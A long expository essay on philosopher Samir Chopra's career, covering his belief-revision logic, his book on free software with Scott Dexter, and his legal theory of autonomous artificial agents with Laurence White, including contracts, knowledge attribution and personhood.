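# Samir Chopra's career in computer science, philosophy of technology and law

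## From programming to a doctorate in philosophy, 1984–2002

Samir Chopra is a philosopher and professor emeritus at Brooklyn College and the Graduate Center of the City University of New York (CUNY). His best-known academic book is probably *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), in which he and Laurence F. White worked out how the law could treat programs that make contracts and gather information for their owners. He has since turned to writing for general readers, publishing a book on anxiety in 2024. The American Philosophical Practitioners Association (APPA) has certified him as a philosophical counselor, someone who uses philosophical ideas to talk with clients about their problems.

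Chopra grew up in India and at school wanted to study literature or history. But social pressure convinced him that the humanities were self-indulgent and that careers were possible only in fields such as technology, science and medicine, he told Richard Marshall in *go hack yourself*, an interview for the magazine 3:AM. So he took a bachelor's degree in mathematical statistics at Delhi University (1984–87) and a master's in computer science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology (1987–89), according to his curriculum vitae. His advisers in New Jersey, Murray Turoff and Roxanne Hiltz, were pioneers of what people now call social networking software. Chopra thought a little about the social implications of computing while he was there but, by his own account, did not develop those thoughts.

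He went on to AT&T's Bell Labs, where he programmed electronic voice and data switches, the machines that route calls and data through a network. In *Rethinking the Machine*, an interview with Clarion, the newspaper of CUNY's staff union, he called it good work but said that the "9 to 5 grind" had dispirited him. He added that he had always been interested in the philosophy of science, and that if he was going to change careers, he might as well make a big change. He told Marshall that he was bored and had been reading existentialist literature along with philosophy of science, and that his mother died around the same time. He said he took up philosophy "as a kind of therapy", hoping that it would reconcile him to a world that seemed cruel. The two accounts are compatible, and the second anticipates the books he wrote decades later.

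Chopra enrolled in CUNY's doctoral program in 1993 and spent seven years there. During that time he taught introductory computer science at Baruch College, introductory philosophy at John Jay College, and networking and the UNIX operating system at New York University. He had enrolled to study the philosophy of science but became a logician. His adviser was Rohit Parikh, whom he describes in *Changing Philosophical Career Paths* as equally comfortable in departments of computer science, philosophy and mathematics. Chopra worked on belief revision, the logical study of how a set of beliefs should change when new information contradicts it.

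### How a set of beliefs should change

Most work in the field starts from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give the standard account its name, AGM. The account represents a person's beliefs as a consistent set of sentences that includes all their logical consequences. This is an idealization, since nobody draws every consequence of what they believe. If new information is consistent with the set, one simply adds it and draws the consequences. If it conflicts, one first removes enough old beliefs to remove the conflict, then adds it.

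Chopra's dissertation, *Belief Structures and Sequences* (2000), illustrates the difficulty of choosing which beliefs to remove. Someone believes that Delhi has hot summers and Tashkent cool ones, then learns that the two cities' summers are indistinguishable. The person must give up at least one of the beliefs, but logic does not determine which. Evidence might help them choose, for example, if the belief about Tashkent rests on hearsay and the one about Delhi on experience.

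The AGM rules do not settle such cases either, and their authors did not intend them to. They are conditions that any acceptable method of revision should meet. In the basic set of six, the result must

- be logically closed;
- contain the new information;
- be consistent, unless the new information contradicts itself;
- stay the same if one rewords the information in a logically equivalent way;
- contain nothing that simple addition would not have produced;
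- be exactly the result of simple addition when there is no conflict.

The rules are based on an ideal of minimal change, under which a person who learns something new should keep as many old beliefs as possible.

Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, pointed out that the six rules do not secure that ideal, because a method he called the trivial update satisfies all of them. If new information is consistent with the existing beliefs, the method adds it. If it conflicts with any of them, the method discards every old belief and keeps only the new information and its consequences. The result is closed and consistent, contains the new information, and does not depend on how that information is worded. The method also satisfies the two rules about simple addition. In a case of conflict, simple addition would produce a contradiction, and since everything follows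 from a contradiction in classical logic, any result stays within the limit of simple addition.

Chopra illustrated how odd this is with the example of a fighter pilot on patrol. The pilot decides that the aircraft ahead is hostile and, as he gets closer, that it has two seats. He then sees the markings of his own air force. Under the trivial update, he would give up his belief about the seats as well as his belief that the aircraft is hostile. Chopra could think of news that might justify giving up so many beliefs, such as the discovery that one is a brain in a vat, but even then he expected a gradual loss of confidence while one tried to confirm the report.

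Parikh's remedy was to divide beliefs by subject matter. Suppose the basic statements used to express a person's beliefs can be sorted into two non-overlapping groups, and everything the person believes follows from a sentence A, built from the first group, together with a sentence B, built from the second. The beliefs then split into two topics. Parikh proved that once the basic statements are fixed, every set of beliefs has exactly one finest splitting, so the division into topics is not arbitrary. He then added a rule, axiom P, which says that if new information concerns only the first topic, the person revises A and leaves B unchanged.

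In his own example, I believe that Barbara is rich and that Susan is beautiful, and nothing else. I then meet Susan and find that she is not beautiful. The trivial update leaves me believing only that Susan is not beautiful, so I lose my belief that Barbara is rich. Under axiom P, I keep that belief and change only the one about Susan. This protection depends on the topics being separate. If I had believed that Barbara made her money as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model, the two matters would have formed a single topic, and learning that Susan is not beautiful might well have required me to reconsider my belief about Barbara.

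Parikh also showed that axiom P is compatible with the six AGM rules by constructing a method that satisfies all seven. It finds the smallest block of topics that the news touches, applies the trivial update inside that block and keeps everything outside it. The method can still discard beliefs unnecessarily. If someone believes *p*, "*q* or *r*", and *s*, and then learns that *p* and *q* are both false, it keeps *s* and discards the other two beliefs. Yet "*q* or *r*" does not conflict with the news, and one could have kept it and concluded that *r* is true. Axiom P limits the loss of beliefs to the topics concerned but does little to reduce it within them. Parikh noted that one could use a better method inside the block. He also discussed a stronger axiom, due to the logician Konstantinos Georgatos, that would preserve "*q* or *r*" in this case.

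### Topics that overlap

Splitting topics was Parikh's idea, and he thanked Chopra, among other readers, for comments. Chopra's own contribution started from two things the idea could not accommodate. The first is that few topics are wholly separate. In one example, Bill Clinton's troubles over Monica Lewinsky had some connection with the bombing of Iraq, which might affect the price of oil, which might affect Chopra's airfare to India. Nobody reasons with all of these beliefs at once, but a newspaper article can bring the links to notice. The second is that topics with no vocabulary in common cannot contradict one another, so if each is consistent, the whole is too. The model therefore cannot represent a person who holds conflicting beliefs without noticing, as most people do.

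Chopra and Parikh (1999), in *An Inconsistency Tolerant Model for Belief Representation and Belief Revision*, proposed a looser arrangement. They developed it in a journal article, *Relevance sensitive belief structures* (2000), and Chopra devoted a long chapter of his dissertation to it. A "B-structure" is a collection of compartments. Each compartment has its own vocabulary and is internally consistent, but vocabularies may overlap and compartments may contradict each other. To answer a question, a person combines only the compartments whose vocabulary overlaps with the question's and reasons from them by ordinary logic. The answer can be true, false, no information or conflict, following a logic devised by Nuel Belnap.

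Suppose one compartment contains *p* and *r*, and another contains *q* and "not *r*". Asked whether *p* is true, the person consults the first compartment and says yes. Asked about *q*, the person consults the second and again says yes. Asked whether *p* and *q* are both true, the person consults both compartments together, finds the existing contradiction between *r* and "not *r*", and answers "conflict".

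If each basic statement occurs in at most *k* compartments, answering a question built from *l* basic statements involves at most *k* × *l* compartments. As long as any *k* × *l* compartments are consistent with one another, the person will answer without contradiction. Chopra gave the example of an airline that accepts 120 reservations for 100 seats. It is prepared to tell each customer that he or she has a seat, and the inconsistency does no harm if 100 or fewer turn up.

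The drawback is that a B-structure can violate a rule most people would not think of questioning: if you accept A and you accept B, you may accept "A and B". The rule failed in this way with *p* and *q*. Chopra was content to accept this. Henry Kyburg, a member of his examining committee, had long argued against the rule, and his lottery paradox shows why. It is reasonable to believe of each ticket in a million-ticket lottery that it will lose, but unreasonable to believe that they all will. Chopra wanted to restrict the rule, not abolish it, and his model at least gives a reason why it fails where it does, because long conjunctions involve more of one's beliefs.

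The weaker part of the model is its notion of relevance. It counts two statements as related if they share vocabulary after redundant terms are removed. But "London is foggy" is relevant to "Delhi is hot" in a discussion of the climates of capital cities, and irrelevant when someone is deciding whether to take an afternoon walk in Delhi. Chopra conceded that his definition was partly syntactic. He wrote that a full account of what a statement is about would solve a central problem of philosophy, and he saw no sign of one coming. The dissertation's second model, which he developed with Georgatos and Parikh, partly addresses the difficulty. It keeps beliefs in the order in which they arrived and lets relevance vary with context.

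Specialists have continued to study Parikh's axiom. Chopra returned to it in 2004, with Pavlos Peppas and Norman Foo, to interpret it in terms of possible worlds. Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019) still started from Parikh's complaint that the AGM rules are too liberal about relevance. *Strong Syntax Splitting for Iterated Belief Revision* (2017) illustrates the complaint with an example in which news about a soccer team changes one's beliefs about how penguins breed.

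Others have doubted whether it was needed or whether it is tenable. In a 2009 dissertation, *Topic-Sensitive Belief Revision*, Parsia argued that one can separate topics by vocabulary without changing the AGM rules, and that strict separation works even for inconsistent beliefs. If that is right, there is less reason to let compartments overlap, though the airfare to India would remain one. Repeated revision poses a harder problem. Williams and coauthors proved that axiom P is inconsistent, in a strong sense, with the rules Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed for revising beliefs repeatedly, which remain the dominant account. Since people revise their beliefs more than once, a theorist has to give up part of either axiom P or Darwiche and Pearl's rules.

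### Sydney and the job search

From its opening chapter, the dissertation uses "agent" to mean a human being or a reasonable simulation of one, such as a highly autonomous program. Computer scientists were also interested in belief revision, because a program that stores facts must handle new information that contradicts them. This interest led to Chopra's first post after the doctorate, as a research associate in the Knowledge Systems Group at the University of New South Wales in Sydney from July 2000 to August 2002, on a fellowship from the Australian Research Council.

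He continued to write about belief revision there and took up related topics. With Thomas Meyer and Aditya Ghose he worked on belief merging, the problem of combining several sets of beliefs into one. It has the same formal structure as social choice theory, which studies how to combine the preferences of many voters into a single decision. The three also studied forms of revision in which new information does not automatically take priority over existing beliefs. Chopra had already criticized AGM on this point in his dissertation. With Dongmo Zhang, Foo and others he wrote on reasoning about actions, including the frame problem, which is how to describe what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. He had earlier presented minimal change of belief as a version of that problem.

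Some of these papers appeared in philosophical journals, others in the proceedings of leading conferences on artificial intelligence. But in two years on the philosophy job market, Chopra sent out 114 applications and got no interviews. He remembered the American Philosophical Association meetings he attended in 1999 and 2001 as among the most dispiriting experiences of his life. He then applied for one job in computer science, at Brooklyn College. The department interviewed him, hired him from September 2002, and assured him that he could also teach philosophy. He gave up research in logic about three years later.

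## Brooklyn College and the book on free software, 2002–2010

At Brooklyn College, Chopra first taught discrete mathematics, artificial intelligence and theoretical computer science. He added a course on philosophy and artificial intelligence in 2003, and in spring 2005 he taught compiler construction and the philosophy of science. His curriculum vitae also lists courses in computer ethics, modern philosophy, philosophy of law, and philosophy and feminism. He and four colleagues shared a $500,000 National Science Foundation grant for a project to bring more people into computing.

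Chopra stopped working in logic around 2005. By his own account, this "was not a very smart move professionally", because his tenure review was due in 2007 and he would have to make his name in a new field by then. After five years he finally had collaborators, research money and a stock of problems that graduate students could have worked on. But he found logic hard and had to work harder than most to get anything done. He thought himself competent, though not as good as the logicians he dealt with regularly. He enjoyed working out the philosophical implications of a model of belief change, but not so much proving theorems about it. So he declined conference invitations and dropped out of joint projects. His papers on belief revision with former collaborators kept appearing until 2010, presumably from work already under way.

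He turned instead to the legal status of artificial agents, on which he had begun to write with White, and to free and open source software, on which he worked with Scott Dexter, a colleague in the computer science department. Dexter received his doctorate in computer science and engineering from the University of Michigan in 1998 and taught at Brooklyn College from then until 2019, according to his curriculum vitae (2021). On his CUNY profile, Dexter describes himself as a computer scientist by training whose research and writing address "a range of humanist questions", and lists free software and the aesthetics of code among his interests.

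In 2005 the two gave papers on the political economy of open source software, the ethics of licenses and the aesthetics of code. Each subject became a chapter of *Decoding Liberation: The Promise of Free and Open Source Software*, which Routledge published in 2007.

### Source code and the history of sharing it

Programmers write source code, which uses words and mathematical symbols that other programmers can read to see how the program works. A compiler translates it into executable code, the 0s and 1s that the hardware runs. Someone with only the executable code can use the program but can rarely find out how it works or change it. Most commercial software companies have distributed only executable code and treated the source code as a trade secret. Chopra and Dexter (2007), in their *Introduction to Decoding Liberation*, noted that lawyers, economists and political scientists had already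 studied the alternative, software distributed with its source code. They wanted to examine the political, artistic and scientific freedoms that might follow from it.

The first chapter of *Decoding Liberation* is a history, and it mainly argues that programmers shared software before secrecy became common. In 1955, a group of Los Angeles organizations facing an upgrade from IBM's 701 computer to the 704 decided to pool their skills. Their group, SHARE, had 62 member organizations within a year and built up a library of routines that any member could use. The book also covers a 1968 dispute in which Calvin Mooers wanted trademark protection for his programming language, TRAC, to stop users from modifying it. Bernie Galler of the University of Michigan replied that the best languages had benefited from users who could change them. On this view, when Richard Stallman started the GNU project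 in the 1980s to write software that anyone could study, change and share, he was returning to an older practice that proprietary software had displaced in the late 1970s.

SHARE's members were mostly companies, and Chopra and Dexter call the group a blessing for IBM because it sped up the acceptance of IBM's machines and probably helped to sell the 704. The episode shows that sharing code is old and useful, but not that the people who shared it objected, as Stallman did, to treating software as property.

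That difference matters for the split of 1998, which they regard as the crucial event. That year, some members of the free software movement adopted the term "open source" and changed their tactics to attract business. Stallman's supporters continued to argue that users are entitled to certain freedoms, while advocates of open source emphasized that open development produces better software. Chopra and Dexter feared that the change would let companies co-opt the movement by adopting its methods without its politics.

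Benjamin Mako Hill, a free software developer and researcher, saw less of a divide. According to Chopra's *Decoding Liberation at the Wolfe Institute* (2007), Hill said at a colloquium on the book in November 2007 that the differences were largely tactical and that the freedoms set out in the movements' founding documents mattered more to the community than any ideology. He described two developers of the Debian operating system who, while arranging to meet, discovered that one was a delegate to the Republican National Convention and the other was going to protest it.

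### Licenses and harmful uses

The second chapter is about those freedoms and the licenses that grant them. The Free Software Definition lists four: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. Under a permissive license, such as the BSD license, a company may improve a program and sell its version as executable code only, so its customers receive none of the freedoms the first users had. A copyleft license prevents this by requiring anyone who distributes a changed version to supply the source code and grant the same permissions.

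Chopra and Dexter asked which kind of license best protects the freedoms that users deserve, and concluded that copyleft is morally superior. Framing the question this way favors copyleft, since a permissive license leaves later users unprotected. A developer who wants to build a closed product on open code has less freedom under copyleft, so the conclusion depends on putting users' freedoms ahead of the developer's. According to *The ethics of free software licensing* (2005), a post on the book's blog, even Stallman, who invented copyleft, thought the two were too harsh on licenses like BSD.

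Stallman holds that distributing proprietary software is always wrong. In *Is proprietary software unjust?*, Rappaport (2018) distinguished libertarian, utilitarian and communitarian strands in Stallman's thinking and argued that none of them justifies this claim. Chopra and Dexter's ranking of licenses could still hold if Rappaport is right, because one free license can be better than another even if selling proprietary software is sometimes permissible.

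They then considered what programmers call "freedom zero", the first of the four freedoms, which lets anyone run a program for any purpose. This would allow a government to use a program to spy on dissidents, so they asked whether a license should forbid that use. The question was topical because the Free Software Foundation was drafting version 3 of its main copyleft license, and people were arguing over proposed language on privacy-violating code and on digital rights management, the technology that restricts what people can do with the films or music they buy. One commenter on the draft compared restrictions on use to a hammer with a notice forbidding its owner to break heads with it.

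Chopra and Dexter discussed the problem at a conference in Chicago in June 2007 and defended freedom zero in a journal article two years later. They compared software to scientific knowledge, which people can also misuse. They argued that without freedom zero, programmers would bear too heavy a moral burden, because they would have to anticipate everything others might do with their code. Most importantly, in their view, freedom zero helps the community deliberate about ethical questions. The second argument seems to me the weakest, because a license could prohibit a few known abuses without requiring anyone to foresee the rest. The third is more persuasive, because people who disagree about war or surveillance can still work on the same program, as Hill's two Debian developers did, and go on arguing.

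The two also noticed that the definition forbids direct restrictions on users but does not address software that restricts them indirectly. Naskali (2021) took up a related problem in *A Proposed Addition to Open-Source Licensing for Improving Freedom of Use*. Open source licenses have traditionally secured users' rights only by letting them modify the code, which is of little help to those who cannot program. Naskali suggested additions to guarantee that end users can run the software freely and without discrimination.

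Chopra and Dexter presented another paper, on economics and "information justice", in Corfu in 2009. Chopra later told Clarion that if economics is about allocating scarce resources, there is little reason to apply the old rules of property to digital products, which are not scarce. The difficulty with this argument is that programmers' time is still scarce. Asked how creators should earn a living, he suggested micropayments and payment for live performances, among other things, and said that the whole infrastructure would have to change.

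### Beauty and criticism

The third chapter uses programmers' testimony to work out what they mean by "beautiful code". It argues that free software offers the best conditions for writing such code, because programmers who know that strangers will read their work have a reason to make it clear, and the strangers' criticism improves both the code and the programmers' skill. An early summary, *Abstract for chapter on free software and aesthetics* (2006), refers to a "worldwide audience of critics and collaborators".

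Published source code does not always attract such an audience. OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet relied on for security, contained the serious vulnerability known as Heartbleed even though anyone could read its code. Liu (2018), in *Freedom Isn't Free*, attributes incidents of this kind to the systematic underfunding of crucial projects.

The fourth chapter makes a more ambitious claim, that closed code damages computing as a science. One can set out the argument in four steps:

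1. A science is objective only if its practitioners make their methods and results public, so that others can criticize them.
2. In computer science, these methods and results include source code.
3. Companies that make proprietary software keep its source code secret.
4. So computer science fails a necessary condition of objectivity to the extent that it is done in this way.

Chopra and Dexter anticipated the objection that secrecy is economically necessary. They answered that even if it is, economic expediency has never distinguished science from pseudo-science.

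The first step has wide support. *Philosophy of Open Science* cites Karl Popper, Jürgen Habermas and Helen Longino among the philosophers who have connected openness with public scrutiny. The second is more doubtful. A company's payroll program is a product, and keeping its code secret hides no scientific result. Where there is a result, others can sometimes test it by writing their own program from the published description. This may even be the better test, since anyone who reuses the original code also reuses its mistakes.

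The best answer to this objection is that published descriptions leave out too much. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout and a coauthor wrote in 1992 that an article about a computational result is only advertising, and that the scholarship is the software, code and data that produced it. *Software Freedom and Scholarship* (2019) quotes them and cites a review of 613 computer science papers, of which only 24.9% could be reproduced. This poor record does not show that commerce is to blame, because academics with nothing to sell also fail to release their code. The argument gives researchers a strong reason to publish the code behind their results, but it is a much weaker argument for making all code free, as Chopra and Dexter imagined at the end of the chapter.

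### Depending on other people's software

The last chapter makes a political argument. People have long extended their abilities with eyeglasses, pencils and abacuses, and they now do so with devices that run on software. Chopra and Dexter call the result a "cyborg world", in which the line between person and machine blurs. They argue that if software is part of how people think and act, whoever controls it has power over them, and that people cannot judge or resist that power if the code is secret. They compare code to natural language, which nobody owns, and connect transparency with the anarchist ideal of eliminating opaque and indiscriminate power.

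Chopra told Marshall, more simply, that people cannot function without their machines, and that if only those who write the software can control it, everyone else gives up some freedom. A commenter in the thread *vision of a world full of code, a cyborg world* (2016), on the forum MetaFilter, objected that this would require everybody to become a programmer, and that Chopra did not apply the same standard to his food or clothes.

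The first half of the objection is incomplete, because people who cannot read code benefit when others can. The comparison with food is better. Most people never see a restaurant's kitchen and rely on inspectors who do. Regulators could inspect software in the same way without its owner publishing the code. The argument for free software therefore needs the further claim that users should be able to change the programs they depend on, or have someone change them. Chopra makes this claim, but it is harder to defend for the software in a car's brakes than for a word processor.

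### Reviews and the fear of co-optation

Most reviewers liked the book. Choice's *Review of Decoding Liberation* called it "exceptionally well-written" and highly recommended it to academic libraries, and the magazine named it an Outstanding Academic Title. In Minds and Machines, Hill (2008) called it a "unique, important, and sympathetic examination" and thought its combination of technical knowledge and philosophy suited the subject well. David Berry recommended it in Theory, Culture & Society as a survey for students, especially those from the sciences. Matt Butcher, in the American Philosophical Association's newsletter on computing, described it as the first sustained philosophical treatment of the two movements, though one painted "with a broad brush". The last point seems fair, since the book covers political economy, ethics, aesthetics, the philosophy of science and political philosophy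 in just over 200 pages.

The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman spoke at the book's launch party and particularly liked the material on aesthetics. In a post titled *Decoding Liberation*, Coleman (2007) wrote that one of the most interesting questions of the evening came from another anthropologist, Anita Chan, who asked what exactly the authors meant by "promise" and "liberation". The introduction does not define either term precisely, and describes the book as partly a utopian hope and partly a fear that "a liberatory moment is slipping away". A reader in Italy commented under Coleman's post to complain about having to pay $95 for a book about free software that had no free version. Routledge had, however, allowed Microsoft's open source blog to post the first chapter.

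Leaked company documents had shown in 1998 that Microsoft regarded free software as a threat. By March 2007, however, it had invited Chopra to exchange ideas at its Technical Summit, according to *Decoding Liberation: An interview with Samir Chopra* (anandeep, 2007), published on the same blog.

Eleven years later Liu judged that much of what Chopra and Dexter feared had happened. Companies often preferred open source software to proprietary alternatives, sponsored its conferences and expected job applicants to have contributed to it, and Microsoft was funding key projects. Liu argued that companies had kept a useful way of developing software and discarded the critique of property behind it. Ridgway's *From Free Software to Open Source* (2026) likewise describes Silicon Valley's giants as built on Linux servers and open source software. Liu supports the original cause, but the commercial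 adoption is not in dispute.

Chopra and Dexter's explanation emphasized the change of language and tactics in 1998, but Liu thinks the movement was vulnerable from the start, because its founders hoped to change the world by changing how individual hackers wrote and used software and had no wider analysis of property under capitalism. The case of Linux suggests that better licenses would not have been enough either. Its copyleft license requires only those who distribute the program to share their changes, so a company can run a modified version on its own servers without sharing anything. The movement lost much of its political purpose through co-optation, but people can still study, change and share Linux as freely as before.

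While working on these questions, Chopra moved his teaching steadily toward philosophy. He joined the doctoral faculty in philosophy at the Graduate Center in September 2008. In January 2010 he transferred, with tenure, from Brooklyn College's computer science department to its philosophy department, and wrote that he was "finally 'home.'"

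## The legal theory of artificial agents with Laurence White, from 2004

While still writing about free software, Chopra began to publish on law with Laurence White, a lawyer at the Financial Services Authority in London. Their first joint paper, *Artificial Agents* (2004), appeared in the proceedings of a European conference on artificial intelligence in Valencia. They followed it with papers on attributing knowledge to programs (2005) and on privacy (2007), and a law journal article on contracts (2009). They brought the work together in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). In *The Law of Artificial Agents*, Chopra describes the book as the first book-length legal theory for artificial intelligence.

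Chopra and White use "artificial agent" to mean a program or robot that acts for a person or organization with some autonomy. The law already has rules for human beings who act for others. A sales clerk, for example, is a legal agent, and the shop's owner is the principal. Contracts the clerk makes within his or her authority are the owner's contracts, and the law often treats the owner as knowing what the clerk knows. The clerk is also a legal person, someone who can hold rights and duties in his or her own name and can usually own property, sue and be sued. Chopra and White's main proposal is that a program could be a legal agent without being a legal person.

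The law has never treated all humans, and only humans, as legal persons. In their first paper, Chopra and White pointed out that English admiralty law allows people to sue a ship, and that other legal systems have recognized temples and idols as persons. Roman law denied legal personality to slaves, and until the mid-19th century English law did not, for most purposes, give a married woman a legal personality separate from her husband's.

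### How a program can make a contract

A contract normally requires two parties who agree on its terms and intend to be bound by them. Suppose a shop's program sells a laptop overnight at a price the program calculated. The program is not a legal person, so it cannot be a party. The owner can be a party, but is asleep and does not know the terms, so it is hard to say how the owner agreed to them or intended this particular contract. Chopra and White call this the contracting problem. In 2004 it already arose in a mild form with shopping websites and with eBay's bidding system, which automatically raises a user's bid up to a set maximum. Chopra and White expected the problem to become more serious as programs began to search for goods and negotiate with little supervision.

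Chopra and White compared five solutions. The first, which most proposed legislation adopted, treats the program as a tool, so that whatever it does counts as its owner's act. The second treats it like a vending machine, with the owner making a standing offer to the world that a customer accepts by using the program. The third relies on the "objective" theory of intention, dominant in American contract law, under which the owner is held to what a reasonable customer would think the owner had agreed to, whatever the owner actually had in mind. The last two treat the program as the owner's legal agent, one without legal personality and the other with it.

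The solutions differ most when a program behaves erratically, for example by offering a $2,000 laptop for $20.

| How the law treats the program | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Mere tool | The owner, who can often recover it from the program's designer |
| Standing offer | The customer, if no reasonable person would think the owner had agreed |
| Objective intention | The customer, on the same condition |
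| Legal agent, not a person | The customer, if the program exceeded its authority. The customer cannot sue the program but may have a claim against its designer |
| Legal person | The program, if it exceeded its authority and the customer sues it. It might then sue its designer |

Authority here includes apparent authority, which exists when a principal lets other people believe that the agent may act. A shop that puts a program on its website gives the program apparent authority to make ordinary sales. So if the price were $1,700 instead of $20, the shop would probably have to honor that price under any of the five solutions, even if the owner had meant to charge more.

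Chopra and White objected that the tool approach is stricter than the rule for human agents, whose unauthorized acts do not usually bind their employers. They thought the approach would become less realistic, and sometimes unfair, as programs grew more autonomous. The unfairness is not obvious, because the owner chose to use the program and can test or insure it, while the customer can do neither. The 2004 paper left aside the economics of allocating risk. The book addressed it, and Chopra maintained in *Artificial Agents and the Law* that treating programs as legal agents allocates risk better.

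Chopra and White were more sympathetic to the theories of the standing offer and objective intention. Ian Kerr, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had argued that both fail once a program settles terms that its owner neither knows nor can predict. They replied that a program could be autonomous without being unpredictable, just as a good employee makes decisions without consulting anyone and still stays within known limits. But they doubted that either theory was the right way to attribute a program's acts to its owner, since the law of agency already does this for human agents.

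Making the program a legal person would add only the customer's right to sue it for exceeding its authority. Chopra and White considered this a small gain, because people seldom rely on that right even against human agents. Personhood would also create new difficulties, since it is unclear whether many communicating copies of a program are one person or several, and a program would need its own assets to pay damages. Other scholars had proposed a "Turing register" that would list programs and their principals much as companies are listed, but it might cost more than it was worth.

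The remaining option was legal agency without personhood. Some lawyers objected that only a person can have the power to bind anyone. Chopra and White answered with the example of Roman slaves, who were not legal persons but could make contracts on behalf of their masters. The example meets that objection, but it does not show that a program can act as a legal agent, since slaves were human beings who understood what they were agreeing to.

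Chopra and White relied on the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's method of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as having beliefs and goals. They argued that if a shopping program sends the buyer the correct details and updates the seller's records, it has shown all the "intention" a court needs, and more reliably than the telephone clerk it replaced. They conceded that Anglo-American law requires an agent to be of sound mind and to understand the act it performs, and that judges or legislators would have to adapt this rule. In 2004 they expected the tool approach to survive for some time, but by the time the book appeared, they were recommending agency as the first change to make.

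### What a program knows

Principals can acquire both contracts and knowledge through their agents. In *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, Chopra and White (2005) asked when a program knows something and when the law should treat its principal as knowing it too. Their book begins its answer with an example from the philosopher Andy Clark. A passer-by asks whether you know the time, and you say "yes" while reaching for your phone. You don't have the answer in your head, but you can easily get it and use it.

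Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, sets out the resulting analysis. A program knows a proposition if and only if

1. the proposition is true;
2. the program has ready access to the information in it;
3. the program can use that information to do its job;
4. the program acquired access to the information by a reliable process.

Amazon's website therefore knows a customer's shipping address if the address is correct, the website can find it in a practical amount of time, it can use the address to send books, and it recorded the address through code that works properly. An address that got into the database by accident would not count as knowledge, even if it were correct.

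The theory's most important application was to Gmail, Google's email service, which launched in 2004 and scanned messages to display relevant advertisements. The Register (2004) warned that law enforcement agencies would exploit the idea that analysis by a computer is not a search. Google answered complaints by saying that no human read the messages. Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents, Knowledge Attribution, and Privacy Violations*, calls this an "automation screen" between a company and its programs. He argues that if the scanning program is Google's legal agent and knows what a message contains, then Google knows it too. Chopra and White, in *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?*, had already argued in 2007 that whether a person or a program gains access makes no difference to privacy, which depends on what the program can do with the information and what its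 owner allows it to do.

The need to attribute knowledge to companies is a better argument for legal agency than the one from contracts. Courts can hold companies responsible for what their computers do without treating those computers as agents. In *Complex Systems and Law*, the law professor James Grimmelmann cites a case in which a court held the utility Con Edison liable for negligently cutting off a customer's power, although a computer had made the decision. But a tool knows nothing, so where liability depends on what a company knew, treating the computer as a tool leaves a gap that agency can fill.

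The argument is weaker on how much the program knows. If it shows an advertisement for flights whenever a message contains the word "Paris", it can use the fact that the word occurs but may have no access to the fact that the writer is planning a trip. Google would then know only about the word, on Chopra and White's own analysis. They recognized that companies would become more exposed as programs got better at extracting meaning, and programs can now summarize a whole correspondence. Google stopped using the contents of Gmail messages to target advertisements in 2017.

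Chopra and White's *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* also has a chapter on tort, the law of compensation for wrongful harm. According to the contents page, the chapter considers liability for programs as instruments, then as agents, and also the liability of their suppliers.

### Personhood in principle

The last chapter of the book discusses whether programs could become legal persons. It distinguishes dependent persons, such as companies and young children, who need others to act for them, from independent ones, such as most adults. According to the introduction, which Chopra quotes in *Artificial Agents and the Law*, artificial agents could in principle meet the conditions for either kind in the right circumstances. Chopra added that the law might coherently treat them as persons for contracts even now, but that legal agency achieves the same results with a smaller change.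 The book presents personhood as coherent and possibly appropriate later, but does not claim that contracts require it.

The case that programs could become legal persons rests largely on how the law has treated companies, ships and slaves. Companies and ships have been legal persons without being conscious, while slaves were conscious but denied that status, so consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient. Nor does a legal person have to be open to imprisonment, since a company is not. In the book's conclusion, which appears in Chopra (2013), *Personhood for Non-Humans (including Artificial Agents)*, the decisive consideration is how programs relate to people. Programs would become candidates for personhood if these relationships grew so rich that treating them as persons was the best way to make sense of their role. Costs, insurance and the ability to control money would also matter,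 and legislatures might have to create the status.

These precedents show that the law can grant legal personhood to almost anything. They are less helpful in deciding whether programs should have it because, as Chopra and White acknowledged in their 2004 paper, companies, ships and temples have human owners or representatives who supply the intelligence.

The publisher's summary of *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* describes Chopra and White as "arguing for the legal personhood of an artificial agent", a stronger claim than they made. Chopra complained of similar misreadings, but the book's last paragraph encourages them. In it, he and White predict that once artificial agents wield significant executive power, denying them personality will gain nothing and will at best be "a chauvinistic preservation of a special status for biological creatures like us".

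### The symposium of February 2012

Frank Pasquale, a law professor, organized an online symposium on the book at the blog Concurring Opinions. Most of the early responses were about personhood, while others dealt with the intentional stance, agency law and contracts. Chopra wrote in *Report on Concurring Opinions Symposium on Artificial Agents* that Sonia Katyal of Fordham was positive about the book but asked whether the case for personhood was as strong yet as the historical case for corporations. Chopra replied by considering how to build such a case from legal and empirical evidence, which suggests that the book had not done so. Ugo Pagallo accepted the book's analysis of agency but questioned several parts of its argument for personhood.

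Grimmelmann argued in *How Law Responds to Complex Systems* that personhood is "hardly inevitable" even for systems that seem to act as a unit. The law can instead look for a human in control, regulate a system's internal rules, or shut it down. Personhood works only if the system holds together as one entity and responds to reward and punishment. As a student, he had tried giving more running time to programs that shared resources, but the reward changed nothing because the programs had no way of registering it. Chopra and White had imagined future agents that would respond to threats of punishment, but an agent would have to be built or trained to do that.

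Ryan Calo, who writes on the law of robotics, objected to the intentional stance. Chopra took him to be accusing the book of primitive anthropomorphism and thought he had badly misread it. Calo also said he did not know whether an autonomous robot was like a hammer, and Chopra asked whether NASA would send a hammer to explore Mars. Robots can do much more than hammers, but one can accept that without attributing beliefs to them. The stance is also easier to defend as a method of prediction than as a theory of what minds are. When Kenneth Anderson of American University asked whether he and White intended it as a method or a theory, Chopra said they wanted to use it as a method and, in doing so, to examine what human intentionality is.

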